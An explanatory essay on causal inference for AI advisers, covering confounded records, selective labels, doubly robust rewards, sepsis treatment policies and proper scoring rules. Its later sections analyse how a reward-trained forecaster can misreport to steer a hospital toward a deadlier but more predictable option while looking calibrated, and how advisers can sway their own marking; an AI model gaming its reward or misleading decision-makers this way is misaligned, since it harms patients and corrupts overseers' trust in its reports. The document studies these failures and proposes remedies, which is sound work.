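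Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the hormone data. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with an invented bonus for taking hormones to represent relief from symptoms. When the bonus was moderate, policies learned by assuming no hidden confounding did worse than giving hormones to nobody, while the cautious policies did better at some values of Γ. When the bonus was large, the cautious policies gave hormones to too few women and did worse than the policies learned under that assumption.

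This is good evidence that ignoring hidden causes can do harm, but weaker evidence that the method finds improvements. The cautious policies helped only for some combinations of bonus and Γ, and a hospital without a trial couldn't tell which Γ to use. Kallus and Zhou also offer a less pessimistic version that limits the total error in the weights, for cases where hidden causes affect only a few unusual patients. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines the same sensitivity model with doubly robust estimation.

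### Outcomes that the decision hides

Courts face a one-sided version of the problem because they learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. Researchers call this *selective labels*, because the outcome a model learns from exists only where the decision allowed it. Banks have the same difficulty, since they see repayment only on loans they granted.

A model trained on released defendants learns the risk posed by people judges chose to release. Judges may have jailed others with the same record because of something they noticed in the courtroom. If they judged well, the model will underestimate the risk of releasing the people they jailed.

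*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to compare a model with judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. The method, *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 152 do. The court has a record of all these outcomes. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 whom the model scores as riskiest. If 50 of those 100 miss court, then 130 of the remaining 800 do, which is fewer than the strict judge's 152.

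Kleinberg and colleagues also used differences between judges in their study of bail. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear in court and 62.7% were arrested again. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the riskiest defendants. By following the model, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime with 48.2% as many additional detentions, or a 75.8% larger reduction with the same number.

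The study's headline figures come from simulating a new policy for all defendants. The policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The second figure is harder to establish than the comparison between strict and lenient judges, because reducing jailing means releasing some people whom judges had jailed, and the figure depends on an assumption about how those people would behave. The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim that judges who jail more people could better choose whom to jail.

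Contraction can't test the release of people whom even the most lenient judge would jail, just as it can't test withholding treatment in cases that were always treated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests filling such gaps with the experts' judgement where they consistently agree. This is reasonable if they agree because of their expertise, but a model would also learn any mistake they all share.

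*Natural experiments*, in which something close to chance decides who gets a treatment, can also help when the records leave out the reasons for past decisions.

### Correcting large records with a small trial

A trial can measure hidden confounding directly, but trials are usually small and may not cover everyone the institution cares about. Kallus and colleagues therefore use a small trial to correct the estimates from a large set of records. They write the true effect as

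τ(x) = ω(x) + η(x)

Here ω(x) is the difference between treated and untreated cases in the records, and η(x) is the correction for hidden confounding. For the invented hospital's asthma patients, the difference is −9.9 and the correction is −9.1, so the effect on risk is −19.

The analyst first estimates ω from the records, using any method for estimating effects. The analyst then gives each trial participant an inverse-probability-weighted score whose average equals the true effect. Finally, the analyst fits a simple function, such as a straight line, to the differences between these scores and the estimates from the records, and adds that function to the estimates.

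Using a trial to correct estimates from records works well when the correction is simpler than the effect. Suppose 100 hospitals like the invented one pool their records, and the benefit of intensive care varies irregularly across ten age groups of asthma patients. A trial with 200 patients has 20 in each age group, so its estimate for a single group has a standard error of about 16 points. But if unrecorded severity biases the estimates from the records by the same amount at every age, all 200 patients can be used to estimate one correction, with a standard error of about 5 points. Adding that correction to each group's estimate from the records preserves the differences between age groups that the trial was too small to detect.

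Kallus and colleagues prove that the corrected estimates approach the truth as both datasets grow, if the correction has the assumed form. This assumption is weaker than assuming no unmeasured confounding, because without hidden confounding the correction is zero, which a straight line can represent. They report that the method beat standard approaches on simulated data and on data from a large class-size experiment, where they knew the effects and tried to recover them from a confounded sample. *Data fusion methods for the heterogeneity of treatment effect and confounding function* (2020) also reports simulations in which combining trial data with records worked better than using the trial alone.

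The method also assumes that people in the trial have the same potential outcomes, on average, as others with the same recorded features. This assumption can easily fail when doctors randomise only patients they are unsure about. Suppose the invented hospital's doctors refuse to randomise anyone with severe asthma. A trial of mild patients would find a benefit of 8 points. Severity is not in the records, so the analyst would take this as the benefit for all asthma patients and lower the estimate from 9.9 points to 8, further from the true benefit of 19. The hospital could avoid this mistake by having doctors record how severe each patient's asthma is and why they excluded anyone from the trial.

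## What goes wrong when observed outcomes become the reward for advice?

Developers often train an AI system by giving each answer a score, called the *reward*, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a system that gives advice, an obvious reward is how things turned out, but outcomes depend on who the advice was for as well as how good it was.

Suppose the invented hospital uses its 20,000 records to train a system that recommends intensive or ordinary care. The hospital thinks intensive care is worth using only if it lowers a patient's risk of death by more than 5 percentage points. So the reward is the estimated chance of survival, minus 5 points if the system recommends intensive care. Intensive care improves survival by 19 points for asthma patients and 4 points for the others, so the best advice is intensive care for asthma patients and ordinary care for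 everyone else.

If the hospital estimates survival from the patient's features alone, its estimate for an asthma patient is 93.05% whatever the system recommends. Ordinary care always earns 5 points more, so the system learns to recommend it for everyone. Following that advice would lead to 500 deaths among asthma patients, compared with 120 if they all had intensive care. Using the recorded outcomes directly has the same effect. The system would receive the full reward for recommending ordinary care to a patient who survived because of intensive care.

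A better reward uses a model that predicts the outcome from the patient's features and the care they received. A doubly robust estimate goes further and corrects that model's errors. The table shows the benefit of intensive care for asthma patients, in percentage points, that each reward implies in four versions of the hospital:

| Reward based on | Original records | Outcome model leaves out asthma | No asthma patient got ordinary care | All severe cases got intensive care, severity not recorded |
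|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features and care received | 19 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 19 | 19 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| True benefit | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Whenever the figure is below 5, the system learns to recommend ordinary care for asthma patients. The doubly robust estimate can correct for an outcome model that leaves out asthma, but not for missing data or unrecorded reasons. If no asthma patient got ordinary care, there are no observed errors to correct, so the estimate keeps the outcome model's prediction, which here comes from a logistic regression. If severity is missing from the records, the estimate treats the mild cases in ordinary care as typical asthma patients.

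The doubly robust reward can also be extreme for a single patient. When the outcome model leaves out asthma, the survival score for ordinary care is −16.7 for an asthma patient who received it and died, and 3.3 for one who received it and survived. Only the average, 0.75, is meaningful. Training on a few such scores can easily push a system towards an option that did well by luck, so pessimistic methods subtract a margin of error for rarely tried actions.

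### When the system's own choices produce the data

The hospital can remove the problem of unrecorded reasons by letting the system choose at random. Suppose the system recommends action a with a known probability π(a | x), which depends only on the features x it receives, and the staff always carry out the recommendation. Among patients with the same x, the treatment is then independent of their potential outcomes, so there is no unmeasured confounding. For every action with a probability above zero, the average outcome among those patients who receive it is the risk under that action, even if x contains no information about severity.

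In the version of the hospital example with hidden severity, half the 2,000 asthma patients have severe asthma, but the records don't show it. If the system sends a random 20% of asthma patients to ordinary care, the 400 patients there include about 200 severe cases, of whom 80 die, and 200 mild cases, of whom 20 die. That gives the correct risk of 25%, whereas the records showed only 10% when doctors kept every severe case out of ordinary care. But learning the correct risk this way would cause about 76 additional deaths, so the earlier limits on whom a hospital may randomise still apply.

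Logs of other people's choices lack this guarantee, because people may act on things they don't record. The system's own logs also lose it if they omit something the system used, such as a doctor's note. An analyst who groups together patients to whom the system gave different probabilities needs inverse probability weights.

The guarantee also depends on the staff following the advice. Suppose doctors override every recommendation of ordinary care for a severe case. Comparing patients by the care they received gives a benefit of 3.6 points. Comparing them by what the system recommended gives 4 points, which is the correct effect of *issuing* the recommendation to these doctors. If the reward still deducts 5 points for each recommendation of intensive care, the system learns to recommend ordinary care for all asthma patients, and the severe ones get intensive care only because doctors override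 it. If the doctors later trust the system and stop overriding it, the severe patients' risk of death rises by 30 points.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Rewarding a system for the difference its advice makes may seem fairer than rewarding it for the outcome itself, but it doesn't change which advice is best for any given patient. An asthma patient has a 94% chance of surviving in intensive care and 75% in ordinary care. Subtracting the 75% from both leaves 19 and 0 percentage points, so intensive care is still the better advice.

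The same is true during training. A common method, called policy gradient, adjusts the system in proportion to (R − b(x)) · ∇log π(a | x), where R is the reward and b(x) is the amount subtracted, called the *baseline*. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of adjustment that most increases the quantity after it. Averaged over the system's random choices, the baseline contributes

Σ π(a | x) · b(x) · ∇log π(a | x) = b(x) · ∇Σ π(a | x) = b(x) · ∇1 = 0

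because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline can reduce noise, however. If the system tries each option on half the asthma patients, subtracting the 75% cuts the variance of each adjustment by a factor of about six, so the hospital needs about a sixth as many patients for the same precision.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use a more specific baseline, which is a prediction of how a recorded sequence of events would have gone if the system had acted differently and everything outside its control had stayed the same. Subtracting that prediction helps separate the effect of an action from luck. They show that such predictions can be easier to learn than a full model of the environment when the environment is harder to predict than the action's effect. Several accounts of what would have happened can fit the same data, but they point out that any of them can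 serve as the baseline, because a baseline doesn't bias the average adjustment as long as it doesn't depend on the action the system chose.

Subtracting a baseline matters more when a hospital compares advisers who see different patients. Suppose one adviser sees 1,000 asthma patients and sends a random half to intensive care, and 155 die. Another sees 1,000 patients without asthma and sends them all to ordinary care, and 120 die. Compared with ordinary care for everyone, the first adviser saved 95 people and the second saved nobody, even though more of the second adviser's patients survived. This comparison measures how much good the advisers did but not how skilled they are, because the first could have saved another 95 people and the second could have saved at most 40.

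A baseline also matters when advisers can choose their cases. An adviser rewarded for survival would prefer patients with mild infections who will recover whatever anyone does. Subtracting the expected survival without the adviser removes that incentive, but the hospital has to define "without the adviser". If the patients an adviser turns down get ordinary care, asthma patients are the best ones to take, because the adviser can lower their risk by 19 points. If the staff treat the patients turned down as they did before, 95% of asthma patients will get intensive care anyway, so the adviser can lower their risk by less than 1 point. The other patients are then better ones to take, because the adviser could lower their risk by 3.6 points.

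### Advice to software agents

Software agents are much easier to experiment on than patients because researchers can return an agent to the same point in a task and try different advice. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) do this in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. They stop an agent partway through a task and have a second language model write 16 pieces of advice. The agent continues from that point once with each piece, which receives a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. Training compares the 16 rewards and changes only the adviser.

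The rewards here are unconfounded because the adviser generates the advice itself, the agent always receives it, and all 16 attempts start from the same point. The reward measures the effect of giving the advice, including when the agent ignores it.

Advice from the trained model raised a small agent's success rate from 22% to 47% on questions that required combining facts from several passages, and from 24% to 50% on simulated household tasks. With an untrained adviser of the same size, the rates were 23% and 20%. The trained adviser also helped larger agents it had not trained with, though not on every task. In one web research test, a trained adviser lowered a larger agent's success rate from 49% to 45%.

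Polezhaev and colleagues also tried subtracting from the reward the agent's average success without advice. They note that in theory this doesn't change the average adjustment, but their training procedure limits the size of each adjustment, so the subtraction can still affect what the adviser learns. For example, once nearly all advice beats no advice, even the weaker suggestions get positive scores. In another version, they ran the agent with and without the advice, using the same random numbers, and used the difference in outcomes as the reward. Both versions improved faster early on, but the comparison used only 20 tasks and can't show which reward is best.

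After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice. It succeeded more often when it asked than in attempts at the same tasks with no adviser available, but the researchers warn that this difference doesn't measure the effect of the advice, because the agent chose when to ask. The main results avoid this problem by comparing all attempts with an adviser available against all attempts without one.

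Even an unconfounded reward can encourage the wrong kind of help. On a self-contained maths problem, the adviser can get the highest reward by solving the problem and telling the agent to copy the answer. This solves the task but doesn't teach the adviser to guide an agent through tasks it can't solve alone.

### Readers' responses to text

Language models can also learn from how people respond to existing text, such as product ratings or upvotes. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) explains how these responses can mislead. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. A model that imitates the highest-rated posts could therefore learn to write hateful text that most people would dislike.

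They instead define the value of a language model f as the average response if random members of the population read random texts from the model:

V(f) = E[g(X)], with X drawn from f

Here g(x) is the average response if everyone read text x. Randomly assigning texts to readers makes it possible to estimate V(f). If Pᴿ(x) is the probability that the experiment shows text x and Pᶠ(x) is the probability that the model writes it, then

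V(f) = E[Y · Pᶠ(X) / Pᴿ(X)], with X drawn from the experiment

Suppose an experiment shows two texts equally often, and their average ratings are 80 and 40. If a model writes the first text 90% of the time and the second 10%, dividing its probabilities by the experiment's gives weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The model's estimated average rating is then (1.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40) / 2 = 76. Lin and colleagues call training a model to increase this estimate *causal preference optimisation*. A doubly robust version adds a second model that predicts responses. This second model can learn from a larger, confounded dataset because the experimental data are used to correct its errors.

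The method requires overlap, which means the language model can write only texts that the experiment could have shown. The researchers consider this unlikely to be a problem in practice, partly because developers often train the model on similar texts first. But if the experiment draws from a fixed collection, any text outside it has a probability of zero, so the condition strictly fails for any model that writes something new. In their tests, the researchers replaced Pᴿ with probabilities from a language model trained on the experimental texts, because chance can make a text appear more or less often than the experiment's design implies. However, the guarantee for the weighted estimate assumes that the experiment's probabilities are known.

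They tested their methods on a dataset of social media comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not, and on an experiment with political texts about Hong Kong. The doubly robust version did better on the comments, and the simpler version on the political texts. In each test, the better version also beat a model trained only on predicted responses, an approach similar to the usual way of training language models on human feedback.

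To imitate extreme confounding, the researchers then reversed every response in the data used to predict responses to the Hong Kong texts. The method that relied only on those predictions got significantly worse, while the doubly robust method did slightly better than before. This supports the claim that a randomised sample can protect against a bad outcome model. But reversed data should not help, and the researchers don't explain the improvement. GPT-4 judged which texts were better. Its agreement with human judges was low, though slightly higher than the humans' agreement with each other.

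### Logs of people using language models

Companies that compare language models using usage logs face the same problem, because people choose which model to use. Suppose half of all users are generous and rate every answer 8 out of 10, while the other half rate every answer 4. If 90% of the generous users choose model A and 90% of the others choose model B, model A's average rating is 7.6 and model B's is 4.4, even though the models are equally good.

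Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine the logs with a small experiment that assigns models at random. They also rerun each model on stored prompts to see what it would have written. If p(m | x, a) is the probability that model a gives answer m to prompt x, and r(x, m) is the average score of that answer in the experiment, the model's value on the prompt is

q(x, a) = Σ p(m | x, a) · r(x, m)

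They prove that the experiment and the reruns are enough to identify this value, so the logs only help make the estimate more precise. The proof assumes, among other things, that the experiment covers the kinds of answers the models give and that the user affects the answer only through the stored prompt. The second assumption fails in a long conversation, where the user's later messages depend on earlier answers.

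Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining logged and randomised ratings of news summaries. They measured how much worse the recommended model was than the best one for each article, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, the average shortfall was 0.0128 for the best method that used the logs and 0.0170 for the randomised ratings alone. With 200 randomised ratings, using them alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

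The method that used only the confounded logs did surprisingly well, ranking second of six across 48 settings. Doubly robust estimation increased the error of several methods when they estimated each model's average value, because the small experiment made the corrections noisy. But the researchers built both the logs and the experiments by resampling stored answers, so the results don't show how inaccurate estimates from real usage logs would be. They recommend a live randomised test before a company acts on such a comparison.

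### Learning to treat sepsis from records

Sepsis treatment has been a major test of learning from outcomes when the system cannot experiment. Doctors repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Researchers usually divide each dose into five levels, giving 25 possible actions every four hours, and reward the system at the end if the patient survives. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), several systems, including the AI Clinician from 2018, learned treatment policies from records of these decisions and their outcomes. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that the AI Clinician could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

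In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained treatment policies on the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients had usually received aggressive treatment and often died anyway, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value. The records contained no similar untreated patients whose outcomes could have shown that doing nothing was worse.

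Treatment looked useless here because the patients receiving it were ill. This error leads to withholding care from people who need it, as does the error in the pneumonia case, where patients looked safe because they had been treated well.

The learned policies were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and treated everyone in a cluster alike. When they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

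Testing such policies on the records is difficult because a patient's treatments have to match the policy at every step. If doctors chose what the policy would have chosen half the time, independently at each of 13 steps, only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, or about two of the 19,275. Estimates based on a model of the patients avoid this problem but can be far too optimistic. In one test, the doctors' policy scored 30 and a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50, but another policy's estimated value was about 70.

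Other researchers describe similar failures. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a policy of never treating critical patients can get an excellent score, because doctors almost always treat those patients and so the ones who died get almost no weight in the estimate. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simulation in which a policy looked good on the records but did badly when researchers ran it on the simulated patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) adds that doctors may get better results than a system even when their decisions have a lower estimated value, because they have information about the patient that the system lacks.

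The AI Clinician's developers replied to one critique in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They saw no sign that their policy scored well by favouring the least sick patients, and argued that when the policy and the doctors disagree, the records give little evidence about which was right. That argument is a fair reply to the claim that the policy is harmful, but it applies equally to the claim that the policy would save lives. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) still reported that a successor was consistently better than doctors, based on three estimates from records.

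### A language model that recommends sepsis treatment

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, try to keep a system close to what doctors do. They train a language model to imitate doctors' choices, then draw eight suggestions from it for each decision. A separate model, trained on patients' outcomes, discards suggestions on which its two internal estimates differ too much, unless that would discard all eight. It then picks the remaining suggestion with the highest estimated value. Another language model writes the explanation afterwards, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the choice.

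Values in this study range from −1 to 1. On 500 patients kept out of training, the system's estimated value was 0.88 and the doctors' was 0.67, a difference of 0.21 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.30). Pei and colleagues say their estimates are neither identified treatment effects nor changes in mortality. They don't claim that the system would cut deaths from 15% to below 5%, which is what the difference would mean if taken literally.

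That caution is justified. The same estimator gave impossible values of −1.5 for random treatment and 1.02 for one version of the system. In a second hospital, the system's advantage over doctors was only 0.06, and the interval included zero. Limiting the system to suggestions that resemble doctors' choices makes untried treatments less likely, but it doesn't remove confounding.

Replacing the language model with an ordinary numerical model that imitated doctors gave a similar improvement, so the language model doesn't explain the gain. Without training on doctors' choices, the small language model had an estimated value of 0.18, well below the doctors' 0.67, though the interval for the difference included zero. A larger model, also without that training, scored about the same as the doctors.

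These scores don't show whether the untrained models were choosing treatments by predicted outcome or by effect. To find out, researchers could give a language model records like the invented hospital's, where asthma patients have the lowest observed risk and the most to gain from intensive care, and ask which patients should get the places. They would need to change the illness and the labels, since the model may have been trained on text about asthma and pneumonia.

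Researchers also need to know what doctors do with the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) sorts critical care physicians' choices into plans the advice mentioned, nearby plans, and other plans. Experts rated the quality of each possible treatment. A reward that counted only cases where doctors followed the advice exactly would miss any influence on their other choices.

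## How should an adviser be scored when its advice decides what is observed?

An adviser can forecast what would happen under each option and leave the choice to someone else. The natural way to reward the adviser is for accuracy, which works well for weather forecasts. But this can fail when the forecasts determine which option someone takes, because nobody sees what would have happened under the others.

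A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster puts a patient's chance of survival at 70%, the score is −0.36 if the patient lives and −1.20 if the patient dies. A rule is *proper* if forecasters can't raise their expected score by reporting something they don't believe, and *strictly proper* if doing so always lowers it. The log score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70% and −0.76 from exaggerating to 90%.

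### Steering towards the predictable option

Suppose a hospital treats a rare infection whose survival rate is 50% with an operation and 10% without one. The hospital asks an adviser to forecast both rates, chooses the option with the higher forecast, and pays the adviser by the log score.

An honest adviser forecasts 50% and 10%, so the hospital operates, and the adviser's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the adviser instead forecasts 5% survival with the operation, the hospital doesn't operate. The other forecast, 10%, is correct, so the expected score is

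0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = −0.33

The dishonest adviser scores better, and 40 more of every 100 patients die. The adviser would look perfectly calibrated in the records, because nobody has the operation and so no outcome contradicts the forecast of 5%.

The same thing can happen with any strictly proper rule that is *symmetric*, meaning it treats survival and death alike. An honest forecaster's expected score is then lowest when the chance of survival is 50% and rises as the outcome becomes more certain either way. With two options, the adviser gains by steering the hospital to the worse one whenever the two survival rates add up to less than 100%, as they can when even the better option often fails. For the hospital's asthma patients, the rates are 94% with intensive care and 75% without it, so the better option is also more predictable and earns the adviser a higher expected score.

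In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can fix this problem if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, treats this result as the central obstacle to using an AI system's forecasts to make decisions. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe a second result from Othman and Sandholm's work, that no scoring rule, symmetric or not, is strictly proper if the forecasts fully determine the choice. An adviser can change its forecast for an option that the hospital won't take without affecting the decision or the score.

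Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that partly solves the problem. If p is the forecast for the chosen option, the adviser gets 2p − p² when the patient survives and −p² when the patient dies. An honest adviser's expected score is p², which is 0.25 if the hospital operates and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the adviser wants the hospital to operate. But the adviser could forecast 40% survival without the operation, instead of 10%, and have the same expected score. The hospital would learn which option is better and how likely the patient is to survive with it, but not how much it improves the chance of survival.

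Chen and Kash extend this rule to decisions with more than two outcomes by having the decision-maker put a value on each outcome. That is easy when the only outcomes are life and death. Hudson points out that people often find it hard to specify their values, which is why a symmetric rule would be useful.

### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper rule is possible if the hospital gives every option some chance and divides the score by that chance. Let Dₐ be the probability that the hospital takes option a after seeing the forecasts, qₐ the forecast for that option, and s any strictly proper score. The adviser's expected score is

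Σ Dₐ · E[s(qₐ, Y(a))] / Dₐ = Σ E[s(qₐ, Y(a))]

where both sums run over all the options. The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't gain by changing them. On average, the score is the same as if the hospital could observe every potential outcome and score every forecast. This is inverse probability weighting with known propensities.

Suppose the hospital takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time. The table compares the adviser's expected scores:

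| How the hospital chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | Operation forecast at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better forecast, log score | −0.69 | −0.33 |
| Always the better forecast, asymmetric score | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The better forecast 90% of the time, log score divided by the option's chance | −1.02 | −1.85 |

The drawback is that the hospital sometimes chooses the worse option on purpose. Out of every 100 patients, 10 go without the operation, and 4 more die than if everyone had it. Cutting the chance of going without the operation to 1% reduces the extra deaths to 0.4 per 100, but the scores for patients who go without it are now multiplied by 100. The adviser loses 230 points for each of them who survives. Measuring an honest adviser's average score with the same precision takes about 11 times as many patients, so the total number of extra deaths hardly changes.

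Precision matters less for an expert who understands the rule and doesn't mind risk, because honesty is the best strategy from the start, but a system that learns by trial and error needs all those patients. Hudson adds that people may be unwilling to carry out a very bad option even occasionally, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

Chen and Kash prove that every proper rule has the form

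S(a, o) = G(P) − G′(P) : P + G′ₐₒ(P) / Dₐ(P)

for every option that has some chance. Here P is the table of forecasts, o is the outcome, and G is a convex function that gives the honest adviser's expected score. G′ is its slope, and the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If the forecasts give an option no chance, changing the forecast for it slightly must not change the expected score.

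Some rules that satisfy the theorem don't need huge scores. In one of Chen and Kash's examples, the decision-maker takes each option with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. With forecasts of 50% and 10%, the hospital would operate on five patients in six, and the adviser would get 0.94 for a survivor and −0.26 for a death. The scores stay small because the hospital takes the worse option more often, which would lead to nearly 7 extra deaths per 100 patients. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, instead suggests using insurance to pass the financial risk from whoever runs the scheme to a third party.

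An incentive to mislead doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that each had some evidence about two urns and reported in turn how likely each urn was to be the desired kind. When an urn was chosen at random and the scores were divided by the probability of choosing it, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the urn with the best forecast was always chosen, they learned to manipulate each other and the decision, but the decisions were often still surprisingly good.

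### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

Chen and Kash assume that advisers care only about their scores. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books it. The mayor will book the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster thinks it is 30%. Reporting 41% lowers the forecaster's expected log score by only 0.03, so the forecaster gains by lying if the kickback is worth more than that.

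Boutilier's solution is to subtract the kickback from the forecaster's payment:

payment = proper score − adviser's own gain from the decision

The forecaster's total gain then equals the proper score, so the forecaster does best by being honest. For this to work, the mayor has to know how much the kickback is worth. If the mayor knows it only to within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the mayor always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. The mayor may also need to pay more to persuade the forecaster to take part.

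Boutilier also assumes that the mayor sees the outcome whatever the decision, as in the umbrella example. The hospital can't assume this. It could subtract a surgeon's fee from Chen and Kash's score, but unless it also randomised, this wouldn't stop the adviser from steering towards the more predictable option.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson avoids both deliberate bad choices and the need to put a value on every outcome by using two or more forecasters. Each one's score is

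own score − average score of the others

With two forecasters, their scores add up to zero. If both know the true survival rates and report them, each scores zero whether or not the hospital operates, so neither gains from making the outcome more predictable.

Suppose both forecasters say that only 5% survive the operation, and the hospital believes whichever forecast for an option is more favourable. If one of them instead reported the true 50%, the hospital would operate, and the honest forecaster would beat the other by 0.83 points on average. If one forecaster claimed that 60% survive without the operation, the hospital wouldn't operate, and an honest rival would gain 0.55 points. Hudson proves that, in any equilibrium, the hospital takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. He also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers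 are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

The proof depends on all the forecasters knowing the true probabilities. Suppose the hospital averages the two forecasts for each option, which Hudson shows also works if both forecasters know the truth. One forecaster knows both survival rates, while the other is right about the operation but wrongly thinks that 45% survive without it. If both report what they believe, the hospital operates and neither gains. But if the better-informed forecaster puts survival with the operation at 4%, the average forecast is 27% with it and 27.5% without it. The hospital then doesn't operate, and the better-informed forecaster beats the other by 0.29. When forecasters have unequal knowledge, one can therefore gain by misreporting to steer the decision towards the option its rivals understand least. Hudson leaves the case of unequal information to future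 work.

In Hudson's experiments, neural networks forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. With ordinary scoring, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, forecasts became more accurate for all the actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed steering that a network had already learned.

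Hudson deliberately created the problem by designing the training to account for how each forecast changed the decision. The experiments show that the remedy can work, but not how often ordinary training produces steering. Hudson suggests that steering could arise in a model that compares possible forecasts by their expected scores, or when developers keep only the best-scoring models. The competing forecasts also came from the same network, sometimes with random parts switched off, so the experiments didn't test a forecaster with a real advantage in knowledge.

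### Advisers who influence the marking

An adviser can also influence how other people judge the outcome. Suppose a system advises against operating and adds that the patient is likely to die of something else. If the patient then dies, assessors who read that note might not count the death against the advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes that the report may affect the decision, but the judgement that determines the adviser's payment must come from evidence outside the adviser's control, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

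Della Penna shows that honesty remains the best strategy if

γ > d + 2Lε

Here γ is what an adviser would lose by misreporting if the judgement were fully independent, and d is the adviser's outside interest in the decision. L measures how much the payment depends on the judgement, and ε measures how far the adviser's report can shift that judgement. If γ = 0.3, d = 0.1 and L = 1, the condition holds as long as ε is below 0.1. Multiplying all payments by ten makes the outside interest relatively unimportant, but raises the limit on ε only to 0.145. The limit stays below 0.15 however large the payments are, so higher payments can offset the outside interest but can't compensate for an ε of 0.15 or more.

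Independent marking doesn't solve the steering problem on its own. After the decision, the adviser can't alter whether the patient with the rare infection dies, but it still gains under the log score by preventing the operation. Della Penna accepts this and relies on other methods, such as Hudson's, to make honesty worthwhile.

### Conditional prediction markets

A prediction market pays many forecasters at once. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. In a *conditional* market, traders get their money back if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing by such markets, an idea he calls *futarchy*. An institution would run one market for each policy and adopt the policy with the best predicted outcome.

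Critics object that these prices don't estimate the effect of adopting a policy. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines a market on whether a nuclear attack will follow an American election. Whether Kim Jong-un stays in power affects both the election result and the risk of an attack. Clinton wins in three of seven equally likely cases and Bush wins in the other four, with one attack in each group. Correct prices therefore imply a risk of 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. But the attacks would happen in the same two cases whoever won, so electing Bush wouldn't reduce the risk.

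*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) makes the same argument about a real market that used points instead of money. The market put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and its prices implied about 5% if NATO did not. A no-fly zone could make war more likely, but declaring one could also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

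Anders_H suggests committing in advance to let the market alone decide. That removes outside influences on the decision, but new information can still distort the prices. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses two of Dynomight's examples, in which a market chooses which of two coins to flip and traders bet on heads. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. If traders will learn which side it is before the market closes, a contract on coin B is worth almost $1 before they find out. If coin B always lands heads, the market will flip it and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, the market will choose coin A and refund the contract on coin B.

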